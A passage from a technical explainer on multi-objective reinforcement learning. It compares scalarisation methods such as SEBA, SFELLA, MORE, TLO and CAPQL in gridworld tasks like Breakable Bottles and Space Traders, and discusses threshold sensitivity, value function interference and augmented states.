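SEBA performed no better than the weighted sum at the original reward scale. Smith and colleagues traced this to a mismatch between the formula and the rewards. SEBA requires alignment values that are never positive, such as minus the number of bottles on the ground. But the gridworlds' rewards tracked changes in impact, with −1 when a bottle fell and +1 when the agent picked it up again.

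SEBA squares the value and negates the result, so both +1 and −1 become −1. Repairing damage therefore scores as badly as causing it. A designer can catch this before training by checking the range of every input to the transform, including the Q-values, and confirming that a better value always produces a higher utility.

The sign error may not be the whole explanation. At the original scale, SEBA and the weighted sum assign the same utility to a total alignment return of −1, because −(−1)² = −1. In Doors, SEBA therefore scores open doors at 44 and closed doors at 43, and its agents left the doors open. When Smith and colleagues multiplied the alignment reward by ten, the utility for open doors fell to 45 − 100 = −55, and the SEBA agents closed them. This calculation predicts SEBA's final score in Doors at all nine reward settings without reference to the sign error.

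SEBA can also be less cautious about small risks than a weighted sum. If an action has a 10% chance of dropping a bottle, its expected alignment value is −0.1. The weighted sum subtracts 0.1, but SEBA subtracts only 0.01.

### Testing whether smoothness helps

Smith and colleagues suspected that SFELLA learned faster than TLO because it responds to small changes in both objectives, while TLO ignores some of them. To test this, they rounded one objective's estimated values before applying SFELLA, using steps from 0.01 to 100. If sensitivity to small changes helps, larger steps should do more harm.

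This is broadly what happened in Breakable Bottles. Rounding the alignment values more coarsely lowered SFELLA's average training score from 6.61 with steps of 0.01 to 4.08 with steps of 1 and 1.39 with steps of 100. Rounding the primary values made little difference with steps of 0.01 and 1, which scored 6.47 and 6.37, but steps of 100 lowered the score to −40.38. TLO scored 1.82.

In Unbreakable Bottles, rounding the alignment values to the nearest whole number slightly improved SFELLA's score, from 27.94 to 28.77, compared with 28.71 for the weighted sum. Rounding may have removed some of SFELLA's excess caution, since it turns an expected loss of 0.4 into zero.

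The experiment shows that the agents need the information that rounding removes, but not that smoothness by itself speeds up learning. With steps of 100, every value between −50 and 50 becomes zero, so the agent cannot distinguish delivering both bottles from delivering none. Rounding therefore changes both which policies are optimal and how easily the agent learns them. Smith and colleagues also note that they had tuned TLO's threshold but not the position of SFELLA's steps. A cleaner test would compare learning speeds using only rounding steps that leave the best policy unchanged.

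### More gold per visit, fewer visits

Another experiment by Smith and colleagues produced a drop that a weight sweep would detect. The agent moves among four tiles and has three objectives: food, drink and gold. The task never ends, and the agent receives these rewards for each step it spends on a tile:

| Tile | Food | Drink | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | +0.1 | −0.09 | 0 |
| Drink | −0.018 | +0.02 | 0 |
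| Gap | −0.001 | −0.001 | 0 |
| Gold | −0.018 | −0.09 | +0.1 to +1.6 |

Smith and colleagues first tested a version without a gold tile. The weighted-sum agent settled on a single resource, while the MORE and SFELLA agents balanced the two. They then added gold and repeatedly doubled its reward from 0.1 to 1.6. Each agent trained for 20,000 steps, with ten runs per reward value, and they counted visits over the last 5,000 steps.

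At a tile value of 0.1, which also had 100 runs, the MORE and SFELLA agents both spent only about four of the 5,000 steps on gold. As the tile value rose, SFELLA's visits kept increasing, although they had almost levelled off by 1.6. MORE's visits peaked at 0.2 to 0.4 and then fell. At 1.6, the MORE agents averaged 40.0 steps on gold and the SFELLA agents averaged 258.4.

Those visits were worth about 64 units of gold for MORE and 413 for SFELLA, a difference of about 349. (Smith and colleagues give the difference as 413.4, which appears to be SFELLA's total.) MORE's total gold reward kept rising while its visits fell, because each visit earned more reward. Whether this is a failure depends on what the designer measures. If the tile always holds the same amount of gold and the designer has only raised its weight, the agent is collecting less gold.

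As the depot inequalities showed, this behavior cannot be optimal under a weighted sum, but it can be under a curved transform. Smith and colleagues explain it by two competing incentives. A larger reward makes each visit more attractive at first, but under MORE the agent soon has enough gold that more of it adds almost no utility, while the loss of food and drink keeps growing.

A simplified model supports this explanation. Suppose gold and one other objective both start at zero, and the agent makes n visits, each adding g to gold and subtracting 0.1 from the other objective. Under MORE, the utility is −e^(−gn) − e^(0.1n), which is highest at n = ln(g/0.1) / (g + 0.1). The same calculation for SFELLA requires a numerical solution.

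| Gold per visit, g | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best number of visits under MORE | 0 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Total gold under MORE | 0 | 0.46 | 1.11 | 1.85 | 2.61 |
| Best number of visits under SFELLA | 0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

The model reproduces the pattern of the experiment without any learning or exploration. Under MORE, a larger reward makes another visit more valuable only until the total gold reaches 1. Under SFELLA, a larger reward always makes another visit more valuable, because the visit's value, g/(1 + gn), rises with g. SFELLA's visits level off at about 5.7 in this model, although Smith and colleagues suggested that they might also fall at still higher rewards.

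To replace the food and drink lost in one step on the gold tile, the agent needs about 28 steps on drink and five on food, not counting moves between tiles. It can therefore spend at most about 146 of 5,000 steps on gold without running down its food or drink. SFELLA exceeded this limit, so its food and drink returns were negative.

But poor exploration could have contributed to the drop. The agents used epsilon-greedy selection, with ε starting at 0.5 and halving every 2,000 steps. At that rate, an agent takes only about ten random actions in the last 5,000 steps. If it had wrongly learned that gold was not worth pursuing, it would have had little chance to correct the mistake.

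Solving the environment exactly would settle the question. It has four tiles and five actions, but the agent also keeps a fading record of past rewards, which a planner could divide into small ranges. The designer would first have to specify exactly what the agent should maximise over an endless task, then compute the best policy at each gold value:

- If the optimal number of visits peaks at the same tile values and falls to about 40 at 1.6, incentives fully explain the result.
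- If it keeps rising, the agents failed to learn.
- If it peaks but stays well above 40 at 1.6, both causes played a part.

The score comparison test is a quicker check. It uses the agents trained at 0.4 as the reference and runs them with the tile set to 1.6.

### Concave terms that encourage exploration

Concavity does not always discourage exploration. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, left the rewards uncurved and added a concave function of the policy's action probabilities. Their method, CAPQL (concave-augmented Pareto Q-learning), maximises the expected discounted sum of

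w · R + α H(π)

where w · R is the weighted sum of the rewards, H(π) is the entropy of the policy in the current state, and α sets the size of the bonus. The second term is the same entropy bonus that policy-gradient methods use to encourage exploration.

Lu and colleagues were addressing a problem with weighted sums. They prove that if policies can choose actions at random, every Pareto-efficient average return in a continuing, discounted task is optimal for some set of weights. In the earlier mining example, no weights selected the mixed site, which has a return of (4, 4). This is consistent with the proof because an owner who tosses a coin between the two specialised sites gets (5, 5) on average, so the mixed site is no longer on the Pareto front. However, the coin toss is of little use to an owner who needs both minerals every time.

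Even when suitable weights exist, they can be almost impossible to use, because the coin toss is optimal only when the two sites have exactly equal scores. The slightest change in the weights makes one site strictly better. The entropy term makes this change gradual. In a single choice between two actions whose weighted rewards differ by 0.1, the best policy picks the better action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.1/α)), which is 99% for α = 0.02 and 53% for α = 0.8. A larger α makes the policy less sensitive to small errors in the weights or values, but also moves it further from what the designer asked for.

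Lu and colleagues tested CAPQL on four simulated robots (Hopper, Walker2D, HalfCheetah and Humanoid). They trained each method five times and used ten randomly chosen sets of weights in each evaluation. CAPQL learned faster and performed better than the other methods on all four robots. Two of those methods were at a disadvantage because they could choose from only five values for each part of an action. A third method had continuous actions, which makes it a fairer comparison, and CAPQL's results varied much less between runs than its results did.

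Further tests on Hopper used α values of 0.02, 0.07, 0.2 and 0.8. Larger values gave faster and steadier learning, but final performance fell at 0.8. A designer who tries such a bonus should therefore exclude it when measuring returns.

A concave curve can also direct more training towards difficult problems. *DecompRL* (2026), a paper on code-writing models, calls such a curve "explorative" when it applies to the fraction of attempts that succeed. For example, if a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)². The slope of this curve is 1.8 when p is 10% and 0.2 when p is 90%, so a small improvement counts nine times as much on the harder problem. The curve changes how training divides its effort among problems, but not which policy is best on any single problem. Because it applies to the average success rate, it does not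 penalise an approach merely for succeeding unpredictably.

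## Setting thresholds and strict priorities

Some curved transforms still let gains on one objective offset losses on another. Under SFELLA, enough extra deliveries can in principle outweigh any number of breakages. To rule this out, a designer can rank the objectives strictly, so that the agent compares actions on the first objective and uses the second only to break ties. But learned values are almost never exactly equal, so the second objective would rarely affect the choice. Thresholded lexicographic ordering (TLO) avoids this by treating all values at or above a set level as equally good.

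### How TLO chooses an action

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) sets out the procedure. The agent takes the objectives in order of priority and does the following for each:

1. It keeps the actions whose Q-value on this objective is at least the threshold.
2. If no action reaches the threshold, it keeps only those with the highest Q-value on this objective.
3. It carries the remaining actions forward to the next objective.

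The last objective usually has no threshold, so the agent takes the remaining action with the highest value on that objective. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) writes the rule as a formula that replaces each value Q with min(τ, Q), where τ is the threshold, and compares the capped values in strict order of priority.

Suppose the depot's designer puts breakages first, with a threshold of −1 per shift, and deliveries second. The robot can work in a busy aisle or a quiet one, and its estimates improve as it trains:

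| Stage of training | Busy aisle (breakages, deliveries) | Quiet aisle (breakages, deliveries) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (−3.0, 8) | (−2.9, 1) | Quiet |
| Middle | (−1.1, 8) | (−0.8, 1) | Quiet |
| Late | (−0.9, 8) | (−0.4, 1) | Busy |

Early in training, neither aisle meets the threshold, so the robot gives up seven deliveries to avoid a tenth of a breakage. It compares deliveries only when both aisles meet the threshold. The robot has to practise in the busy aisle before that aisle can meet the threshold, but until then TLO selects the quiet aisle. All its practice in the busy aisle therefore comes from exploration, and if exploration ends too soon, the robot never reaches the stage shown in the last row of the table.

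The risk is different if deliveries come first, with a threshold of five. The robot then disregards breakages until it expects some action to lead to five deliveries. It can't meet this threshold with the null policy of standing still, which immediately meets the breakage threshold when breakages come first.

### Agents that stop acting

In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021), Vamplew, Foale and colleagues tested several lexicographic rules on agents that had to complete a task without damaging their surroundings. Smith and colleagues describe a form of paralysis found in the TLO agents in this work. During training, exploration led the agents into states where every action that would finish the task carried too much risk, and they stopped doing anything useful. The problem went away as the agents explored less and no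 longer entered those states.

The Breakable Bottles task shows how this can happen. Three tiles separate the source of the bottles from the destination. An agent carrying two bottles has a 10% chance of dropping one on each tile, so its chance of a drop along the way is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. An agent carrying one bottle never drops it. Suppose the threshold allows an expected loss of 0.1 bottles, and a random action makes the agent pick up a second bottle, which it can't put back. Setting off would then have an expected loss of 0.27 bottles and waiting would have none, so TLO makes the agent wait, even though every step lowers its task reward by 1.

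Waiting is the correct choice under TLO in that state, so more accurate values would not end the paralysis. The agent has to learn not to pick up the second bottle. Carrying the bottles one at a time takes 14 steps and scores 50 − 14 = 36, which matches the TLO agents' final score. Extra exploration may not help, because it gets the agent out of the state sooner but also leads it there more often.

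Random actions can also make safe behaviour look risky. Unlike Q-learning, whose updates assume that the agent will choose greedily from the next step onwards, some methods estimate the value of the policy with its random actions included. Suppose a delivery takes 20 steps, the robot acts randomly with probability ε at each step, and 30% of random actions break something. The expected number of breakages is then 20 × 0.3 × ε = 6ε. With a threshold of −0.2, every delivery looks unacceptable until ε falls to about 0.03, however well the robot has learned the route.

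### Learning curves in Breakable Bottles

In some TLO runs in Breakable Bottles, Smith and colleagues saw the task return level off around episode 2,000 and catch up with SFELLA's only around episode 4,000. They attribute the stall to paralysis and to TLO's indifference to the task while the agent is still learning to meet the alignment threshold.

Although TLO put alignment first, its alignment return also lagged about 100 to 200 timesteps behind SFELLA's until it levelled off. So the agents with a strict priority on avoiding damage learned to avoid it more slowly than agents that balanced both objectives. Smith and colleagues suggest this is probably because TLO stops rewarding improvement once alignment reaches the threshold, while SFELLA always rewards it.

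Under that explanation, the designer's choice of threshold causes part of the lag. If a loss of 0.1 bottles is acceptable, an agent that loses 0.1 has done what the designer asked, even if another agent loses none. Counting the runs that miss the threshold at each stage of training would show whether TLO agents were also slower to meet it.

### Small errors near the threshold

TLO is very sensitive to errors in the values it compares. With a weighted sum, an agent that chooses the wrong action because of a small error loses little utility, since the two actions must have had nearly equal scores. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a threshold makes the loss much larger. Action 1 has values of (10, 5) and action 2 has values of (8.5, 6). Utility is the second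 value, minus 100 if the first value misses the threshold. With a threshold of 8.8 (the paper prints 0.88, but the example requires a number between 8.5 and 9), action 1 has a utility of 5 and action 2 has a utility of −94. An error of +0.5 in the first value of action 2 makes its utility appear to be 6, so the agent chooses it and loses 99.

In *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew and colleagues measured how often such mistakes happen when value estimates are too high, as they often are in Q-learning. They used a version of Deep Sea Treasure with ten Pareto-optimal policies, four of which can be optimal under a weighted sum. To isolate the effect of overestimation, they left out learning. They treated each policy as a single action with known returns for treasure and time, added positive errors to those returns, and let the agent choose the action that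 then looked best.

They compared a weighted sum, Chebyshev scalarisation and TLO with a threshold on time. For each rule, they drew the weights or threshold 1,000 times from ranges that made each policy the right choice about equally often, where the rule allowed it. They repeated this for errors of different sizes, up to 5. In one set of trials every return had the same error, and in the other each return had its own random error between zero and the maximum.

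When all the errors were equal, the weighted sum made no mistakes, because every policy's score rose by the same amount. TLO made many mistakes even when the errors were very small, and nearly all its choices were wrong when they were large. Chebyshev scalarisation fell in between. TLO's mistakes also led to larger losses than Chebyshev's, measured as a share of the loss from the worst possible choice.

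For example, with a time threshold of −13, a policy that returns 18.5 treasure in 14 steps just misses the threshold and ranks eighth, behind seven faster policies that meet it. Adding 2.5 to every return raises its time to −11.5, which meets the threshold, and its treasure to 21, the highest among the qualifying policies. The policy now ranks first, so the agent chooses it even though it is too slow and the designer prioritised time.

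Under TLO, adding the same error to every policy's time is equivalent to loosening the threshold by that amount. Here, the agent behaves as though the threshold were −15.5. This also explains why small errors do so much damage. Each policy takes a whole number of steps, and Vamplew and colleagues drew thresholds uniformly between −20 and 0. For an error δ below 1, the agent chooses the wrong policy whenever the threshold is less than δ above the time of any policy except the fastest. This happens in about 9δ/20 of draws, or 9% for an error of 0.2 and 45% as the error approaches 1.

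When the errors differed between policies, all three rules did worse for the same average error. The weighted sum made mistakes too, though it was still much more reliable than TLO. Chebyshev scalarisation chose wrongly more often than the weighted sum, but when the errors were larger it lost slightly less utility by the normalised measure.

Because these trials involved no learning, they show how a given error affects TLO, but not how large the errors are in a trained agent. A learning agent's errors also affect which data it collects, and that data can correct the errors or make them last.

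### A threshold for the whole task, applied one step at a time

Q-learning relies on the Bellman optimality equation, in which an action's best value is its reward plus the best value available from the next state. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this equation does not hold under TLO, so Q-learning loses its theoretical guarantees.

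Capping stored values at the threshold can make an agent reject an action that meets the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10, an action has a reward of −2, and the next state is worth 12. The action's total value is 10, which meets the threshold. But if the agent stores the next state's value as min(10, 12) = 10, it calculates the total as 8 and rejects the action.

Storing uncapped values avoids that mistake, but agents can still learn the wrong policy when outcomes are random. Ding and colleagues trained agents on Space Traders, in which a ship travels from planet A to planet B and back. On each leg, the agent can fly directly, fly indirectly or teleport. The first objective is to return safely, with a threshold of 88%, and the second is to save time. The best policy is to fly directly on the way out and indirectly on the way back, but only one of 20 runs ended with that policy.

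Most runs learned the reverse, flying indirectly out and directly back, which is safe enough but slower. At planet B, both kinds of flight meet the 88% threshold, and the direct one is faster, so the agent always chooses it there. It does not account for the attempts that failed before reaching B. The direct flight out fails 10% of the time, and adding the risk of a direct flight back brings the overall success rate below 88%, so the agent has to take the slower route out.

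Ding and colleagues plotted the policy that each agent considered best after every episode. With a constant learning rate, the agents kept switching policies, and some ended with one that missed the threshold. When the learning rate instead fell to zero over training, all 20 agents settled on the same suboptimal policy. Noise in the values explained the switching, but not the preference for the suboptimal policy.

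Changing the rewards solved the problem in the original task. Ding and colleagues gave the agent −1 instead of 0 on the first objective for a failed journey, and lowered the threshold to match, from 0.88 to 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. With a decaying learning rate, all 20 runs then found the best policy. But when they added an intermediate state that delayed the penalty for a failed direct flight, the agents again chose the wrong route.

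### Rules that serve the worst-off objective

A max-min rule always gives priority to the objective with the lowest return, so the order of priority can change. Smith and colleagues describe a version of TLO that approximates this rule by bringing every objective up to its threshold before trying to raise any of them further.

The result depends on how the designer scales the objectives. With raw returns, the depot's first robot earns (8, −1) and the null policy, which stands still, earns (0, 0). Their lowest returns are −1 and 0, so max-min selects the null policy. If the designer instead rescales both objectives from 0 to 1, so that nine deliveries score 1 and 20 breakages score 0, the first robot scores 0.89 on deliveries and 0.95 on breakages, while the null policy scores 0 and 1. Max-min now selects the first robot, because its lowest score is 0.89 and the null policy's is 0.

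One way to find a max-min policy is to treat the task as a game. The agent chooses a policy to raise the weighted sum of the returns, while an opponent chooses the weights, which must add up to 1, to lower it. The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the lowest return, so the agent has to raise that return.

Without further changes, the two players can keep switching strategies in response to each other. In the mining example, the sites yield (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If the first mineral has a weight of 0.6, the agent does best by mining only the first site. The opponent then moves all the weight to the second mineral, the agent abandons the first site, and so on. Each time, the agent stops collecting data on sites it will soon need.

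Entropy regularisation reduces these swings by adding an entropy bonus to the agent's score. With a bonus of size 2 and the same weights, the agent chooses the first site 58% of the time and each of the others 21% of the time. The designer can add a similar term for the opponent, so that it spreads the weights and the agent keeps learning about every objective. At equal weights, however, the agent with the bonus averages only 4.77 of each mineral, compared with 5 if it chose between the two specialised sites with equal probability.

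### Setting and testing a threshold

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* calls the choice of threshold "somewhat arbitrary", but a designer can narrow it down by measuring reference policies. Suppose the most careful robot that still does useful work makes six deliveries with two breakages. With a breakage threshold of −1, TLO ranks the null policy above that robot, so the designer should expect training to produce a robot that stands still. If instead a robot can make eight deliveries with 0.8 breakages, the threshold is achievable, and a robot that stands still has failed to learn.

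The threshold should also leave room for error on both sides. In the Deep Sea Treasure example, a threshold of −13 accepts the 13-step policy with no margin, so any underestimate rules it out. A threshold of −13.5 accepts and rejects the same policies but tolerates errors of almost 0.5 in either direction. If the designer knows the estimated values tend to be too high, a stricter threshold can compensate, but it makes paralysis more likely.

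A designer who rescales a reward must also rescale its threshold. If the penalty for each breakage rises from 1 to 10, a threshold of −1 allows only a tenth of a breakage per shift.

A relative threshold is another option. *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method that usually replaces exploratory actions it has learned to rate as undesirable with ones that score at least the average for the current state. At least one action always meets that standard, so the agent can always act. But even the best available action may be dangerous, or may be to do nothing. According to the paper, a very high threshold would limit exploration, and a very low one would lose the safety benefit.

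The designer can then train agents at several thresholds, as in a weight sweep. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) did this with a simulated spider that had to reach a goal beyond two pits of lava while random noise disturbed its movements. The spider took the long way round when the maximum failure probability was 5% and went straight between the pits when it was 20%. The behaviour was consistent across trials, so the threshold controlled risk as intended, at least at those two settings.

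In such a sweep, loosening the threshold should never lower the second objective's return, as long as some policy meets the strictest setting, because a looser threshold allows every policy that a stricter one does. If the robot makes fewer deliveries when the designer permits more breakages, it has not found the best policy that meets the looser threshold. Either it has failed to learn, or TLO's step-by-step choices have led it to the wrong policy, as in Space Traders.

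To tell these apart, the designer should record how often no action meets the threshold and how often only useless actions meet it. Plots of the preferred policy over time, like those of Ding and colleagues, also help. Frequent switching across the threshold suggests noisy values, while a stable but wrong choice suggests a fault in how the agent applies the threshold.

### When a strict priority is the right choice

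A strict priority suits tasks in which one objective must meet a minimum standard and the other is optional. Smith and colleagues accept that TLO is probably the best choice when safety must reach a certain level before performance matters. Its clear lead over SFELLA in Sokoban fits that view. They also suggest that TLO may limit the effect of unusually large rewards, since the agent gains nothing from exceeding the threshold and cannot use a large task reward to make up for missing it. The threshold used to get these results already suited the tasks.

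An agent whose finished policy follows a strict priority can still act unsafely during training. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that algorithms by Skalse and colleagues provably converge under a strict order of objectives, but the proofs do not guarantee safety during learning. If damage during training is unacceptable, the designer can use action masking, which removes forbidden actions from the agent's choices while it learns.

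Masking requires the designer to know which actions to forbid, and a poorly chosen mask can cause the same paralysis as TLO. In Breakable Bottles, a mask that stops an agent from setting off with two bottles would leave it stuck at the source. The mask should instead stop it from picking up the second bottle.

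## Estimating vector values while the agent explores

Small errors near a threshold can lead an agent to the wrong action, but with a curved utility function, an agent can also choose wrongly when its estimates are exact. A Q-vector averages the outcomes that may follow an action, and the utility of that average can be far from the utility of the individual outcomes. Vamplew and colleagues named this problem value function interference in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* and demonstrated it on two very small tasks.

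### When an accurate average gives the wrong answer

Both tasks use the earlier utility function, twice the first objective minus the product of the other two. The simpler task is the earlier choice between two actions. Action 1 leads to either (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1), each with a utility of 9, but the agent stores only their average, (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of 5. It therefore prefers action 2, which has a utility of 7, even if the designer cares about the utility of each episode.

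Vamplew and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on this choice for 500 episodes, with 100 trials at each combination of learning rate and starting exploration rate. The exploration rate ε fell steadily to zero over each trial. They also used optimistic initialisation, which means starting every estimate high enough to make untried actions look attractive. The starting value was (12, 0, 0), which is worth 24.

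At learning rates up to 0.7, the agent ended up preferring action 2 in all but one trial. Only very high rates worked. At a rate of 0.9, the estimate nearly equals the latest outcome, and either outcome alone is worth 9. Vamplew and colleagues think such high rates are unlikely to work in more complex random tasks, where an agent has to average out the noise.

More exploration can't correct this mistake, because each extra trial of action 1 tends to make the agent's average more accurate, and the accurate average is worth 5.

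### The same error in a task without randomness

The other task has no randomness of its own. The agent starts in state A and moves to state B or state C, where it takes one more action:

| State after A | Final action | Return | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | (7, −1, −5) | 9 |
| B | 2 | (7, −5, −1) | 9 |
| C | 1 | (8, −3, −3) | 7 |
| C | 2 | (0, −5, −5) | −25 |

The agent should go to B and take either action. Because the two actions are equally good, Q-learning agents usually choose between them at random. The estimated value of going to B then drifts towards the average, (7, −3, −3), and its utility drifts towards 5. Going to C has a utility of 7, so the agent goes to C.

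A weighted sum avoids this problem, because any average of two vectors with the same score also has that score. With other curves, the average can instead score higher than the vectors it combines. Suppose a mine owner values only the smaller of two mineral yields. One road leads to a site yielding (4, 4), and another leads to a fork between sites yielding (10, 0) and (0, 10). Both sites beyond the fork are worth 0, so an agent that gets there picks one at random. Their average is (5, 5), which appears to be worth 5, so the agent takes the road to the fork and earns a utility of 0 in every episode.

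Vamplew and colleagues again ran 100 trials of 500 episodes per setting. With random tie-breaking, most agents ended up going to C over large parts of the sweep, especially at middling learning rates. This happens because the estimate for B is a mix of its two outcomes, and under the utility function C looks better whenever the less common outcome makes up more than about 15% of the mix. If the estimate matches one outcome exactly and the agent then experiences the other, the new outcome's share equals the learning rate, so a single update makes C look better at any learning rate between about 0.15 and 0.85. A lower rate leaves the estimate close to the first outcome, and a higher rate moves it almost all the way to the second.

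They then replaced random tie-breaking with a fixed rule. Agents that broke ties by choosing the lower-numbered action ended with the wrong policy in 1,493 fewer trials, almost 30% of the total. This rule might have helped only because action 1 in state A leads to B, so they also tested agents that broke ties by choosing the higher-numbered action. These agents still ended with the wrong policy in 1,385 fewer trials. The bias towards action 1 therefore accounts for at most 108 of the 1,493, and consistent tie-breaking explains the rest.

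But some settings still produced the wrong policy in every trial. Vamplew and colleagues suspected that the agent's preferred action in B was changing while its estimates settled. To test this, they returned to random tie-breaking and slightly lowered the first reward of action 2 in B. Going to B and taking action 1 was still worth 9, and going to C was still worth 7. With a reduction of 0.0001, the agent found the best policy in almost every trial at every setting, and with a larger reduction it did so in every trial.

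Optimistic initialisation probably explains why such a small change worked better than a fixed tie-breaking rule. Each visit lowers the estimate for the action the agent has just tried, which makes the other action look better, so the agent keeps alternating. At a learning rate of 0.1, this would continue for more than 300 visits to each action if the two were exactly equal, which is longer than a 500-episode trial allows. With the reduced reward, the agent stops returning to action 2 after about 110 visits. At a rate of 0.7, the estimates settle within about 30 visits, after which the tie-breaking rule matters. This fits the finding that the fixed rules helped most at 0.7.

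Exact ties may be rare in larger tasks, but agents still change their preferred actions often. Schaul and others found that deep Q-network agents do so extremely often during training. Vamplew and colleagues cite this finding and expect multi-objective versions of these agents to be particularly prone to interference, but they tested only agents that store each value in a table.

### Why raising exploration is not a safe default

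In the three-state task, increasing ε tended to make matters worse, although it is a designer's natural response when an agent seems to have settled too early. As Vamplew and colleagues raised the starting exploration rate, agents ended with the wrong policy across a wider range of learning rates.

They did not isolate the reason, but they note that the estimate for B depends on how often the agent has recently taken each action there. If the agent mostly repeats one action, the estimate stays close to that action's outcome, and B still looks better than C. Random actions make the mix of actions more even, which can push the estimate past 15%. Once the agent prefers C, it returns to B only by exploring, so it has fewer chances to revise that preference as ε falls.

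This puts the designer in a difficult position, because multi-objective agents may need more exploration than single-objective ones, as earlier work cited by Vamplew and colleagues suggests. The designer should therefore test different values of ε. If performance falls as ε rises, even when the designer measures the policy without random actions, interference is a possible cause.

Vamplew and colleagues suggest two ways to remove interference instead of managing it. One is for the agent to learn the distribution of returns for each action, not just the average. For action 1 in the simpler task, it would store both outcomes with their probabilities, apply the utility function to each and get an expected utility of 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 9 = 9. This requires more memory and data per action.

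The other option is to convert the rewards into a single number before learning. At each step, the agent's reward is the change in the utility of its return so far. Without discounting, these changes add up to the change in utility over the whole episode, so the agent learns the average utility directly. However, it no longer has a separate value for each objective, which makes its choices harder to explain and prevents it from learning policies for several utility functions at once.

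### Keeping past rewards in the state

An agent with a nonlinear utility function also needs its past rewards as part of its state. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives a two-step example. The first step yields (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability. The agent then chooses between the same two rewards, and its utility is the smaller of the two objectives' totals. An agent that knows its first reward can choose the other one and finish with (4, 4) every time, for a utility of 4. An agent that doesn't know it chooses wrongly half the time and averages 2.

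This larger state, called an augmented state, also includes the time step because rewards are discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 adds 8.1 to the total return if it arrives after two steps, but only 1.2 after 20. The best action can therefore differ between two visits to the same place with the same past rewards if they happen at different time steps. Vamplew and colleagues warn that without the time step, the agent may never settle on a stable policy.

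Including past deliveries and breakages in the state gives the agent a much larger space to explore. Suppose the depot robot can be in 100 positions and can finish a shift with up to 10 deliveries and 20 breakages. Its 100 states become as many as 100 × 11 × 21 = 23,100, before counting time steps. What it learns about a shelf after two deliveries and one breakage doesn't automatically apply after three deliveries and one breakage. Random actions also spread its experience across more states, because each accidental breakage moves it to a part of the space it may rarely have visited. An exploration schedule that was long enough with a weighted sum may therefore be far too short with a curve.

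Some tasks don't need the larger state. For example, if the agent receives rewards only at the end of an episode, the past return is always zero when it chooses an action. Vamplew and Foale say the policy doesn't need the larger state in fully deterministic environments either, although a Q-learning agent may still need the past return to calculate each action's utility.

Their main point is that an agent with an augmented state still needs rewards after training ends. Its policy depends on past rewards, so it can't tell which state it is in if the reward signal stops, whereas an ordinary agent with a fixed policy can run without rewards. This causes no difficulty in a video game, where the same program supplies rewards before and after deployment. But developers often train robots with thermal cameras, motion capture or other equipment used only to measure the reward. Removing that equipment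 could make a well-trained multi-objective robot perform badly, even if its ordinary sensors still work.

Vamplew and Foale propose training a reward model, which predicts the reward from the state, the action and the next state. The designer can fit it directly to rewards recorded during training. But substituting predictions for real rewards only at deployment can fail. In their example, the model would predict the average first reward, (2, 2). The agent never saw this value during training and can't tell from it which reward it actually received, so it would again average 2. If a different first action led to a certain (3, 3), the agent would do better to take it and earn 3. If real rewards won't be available later, the designer should train the agent on predicted ones from the start.

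### What worked when the environment was random

Adding the current episode's past rewards to the state does not always give the agent enough information. In the Space Traders task, which has an 88% success threshold, a ship that reaches B has a success reward of zero so far, whichever route it took. The agent therefore cannot use past rewards to account for the ships that failed on the way.

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020) introduced the task in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* and showed that agents usually choose a worse policy than the best fixed one. Their usual choice, indirect out and direct back, succeeds 90% of the time with an average time penalty of 19.9. The best fixed policy, direct out and indirect back, has the same success rate with a penalty of only 14.5.

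Ding and colleagues compared the standard agent with three remedies, running each for 20,000 episodes in 20 trials. The first was the changed reward, −1 for a failed journey. The second was MOSS, an algorithm that also tracks how often the agent reaches each state and what it earns in episodes that miss that state. It uses these statistics to estimate each action's effect on the average over all episodes. The third, called policy-options, makes the agent choose one of the nine complete policies at the start of each episode and follow it until the episode ends.

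They tested some of the remedies on two variants. One swaps the time penalties between the two legs, so that the best policy is to go out indirectly and come back directly. The other delays the penalty for a failed direct flight out. The table shows how many of the 20 trials ended with the best policy. Dashes mark combinations they did not report.

| Method | Original task, constant learning rate | Original task, falling rate | Swapped times, falling rate | Delayed failure, falling rate |
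|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| Changed reward | 10 | 20 | – | 0 |
| MOSS | 15 | 20 | 0 | – |
| Policy-options | 14 | 20 | 19 | 20 |

The variants show that two of the three remedies depend on details of the task. The changed reward, for example, works only if the penalty arrives before the agent reaches B. On the original task alone, all three look like complete solutions once the learning rate falls to zero.

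MOSS failed on the swapped task because of exploration. Under the best policy for that task, every ship reaches B, and a direct flight back succeeds 90% of the time. But MOSS calculates its statistics from all episodes, including those in which the agent explored by taking a risky route out. If more than about 2.2% of outward journeys fail, the estimated overall success rate for flying back directly falls below 88% (0.978 × 0.9 = 0.88), and the agent rejects the correct action. The standard agent would probably have solved this variant, because it habitually flies back directly, which is the correct action in this task. Ding and colleagues also tried collecting the statistics in a separate phase using only the agent's preferred policy, but that version failed too.

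Policy-options was the only reliable remedy, but it won't scale because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With three actions, it rises from 3² = 9 for two states to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 for ten. Ding and colleagues also discuss Vincent's K-learning, which usually solves the original task. It bases its values on the full path taken so far, so its table also grows exponentially with the number of states.

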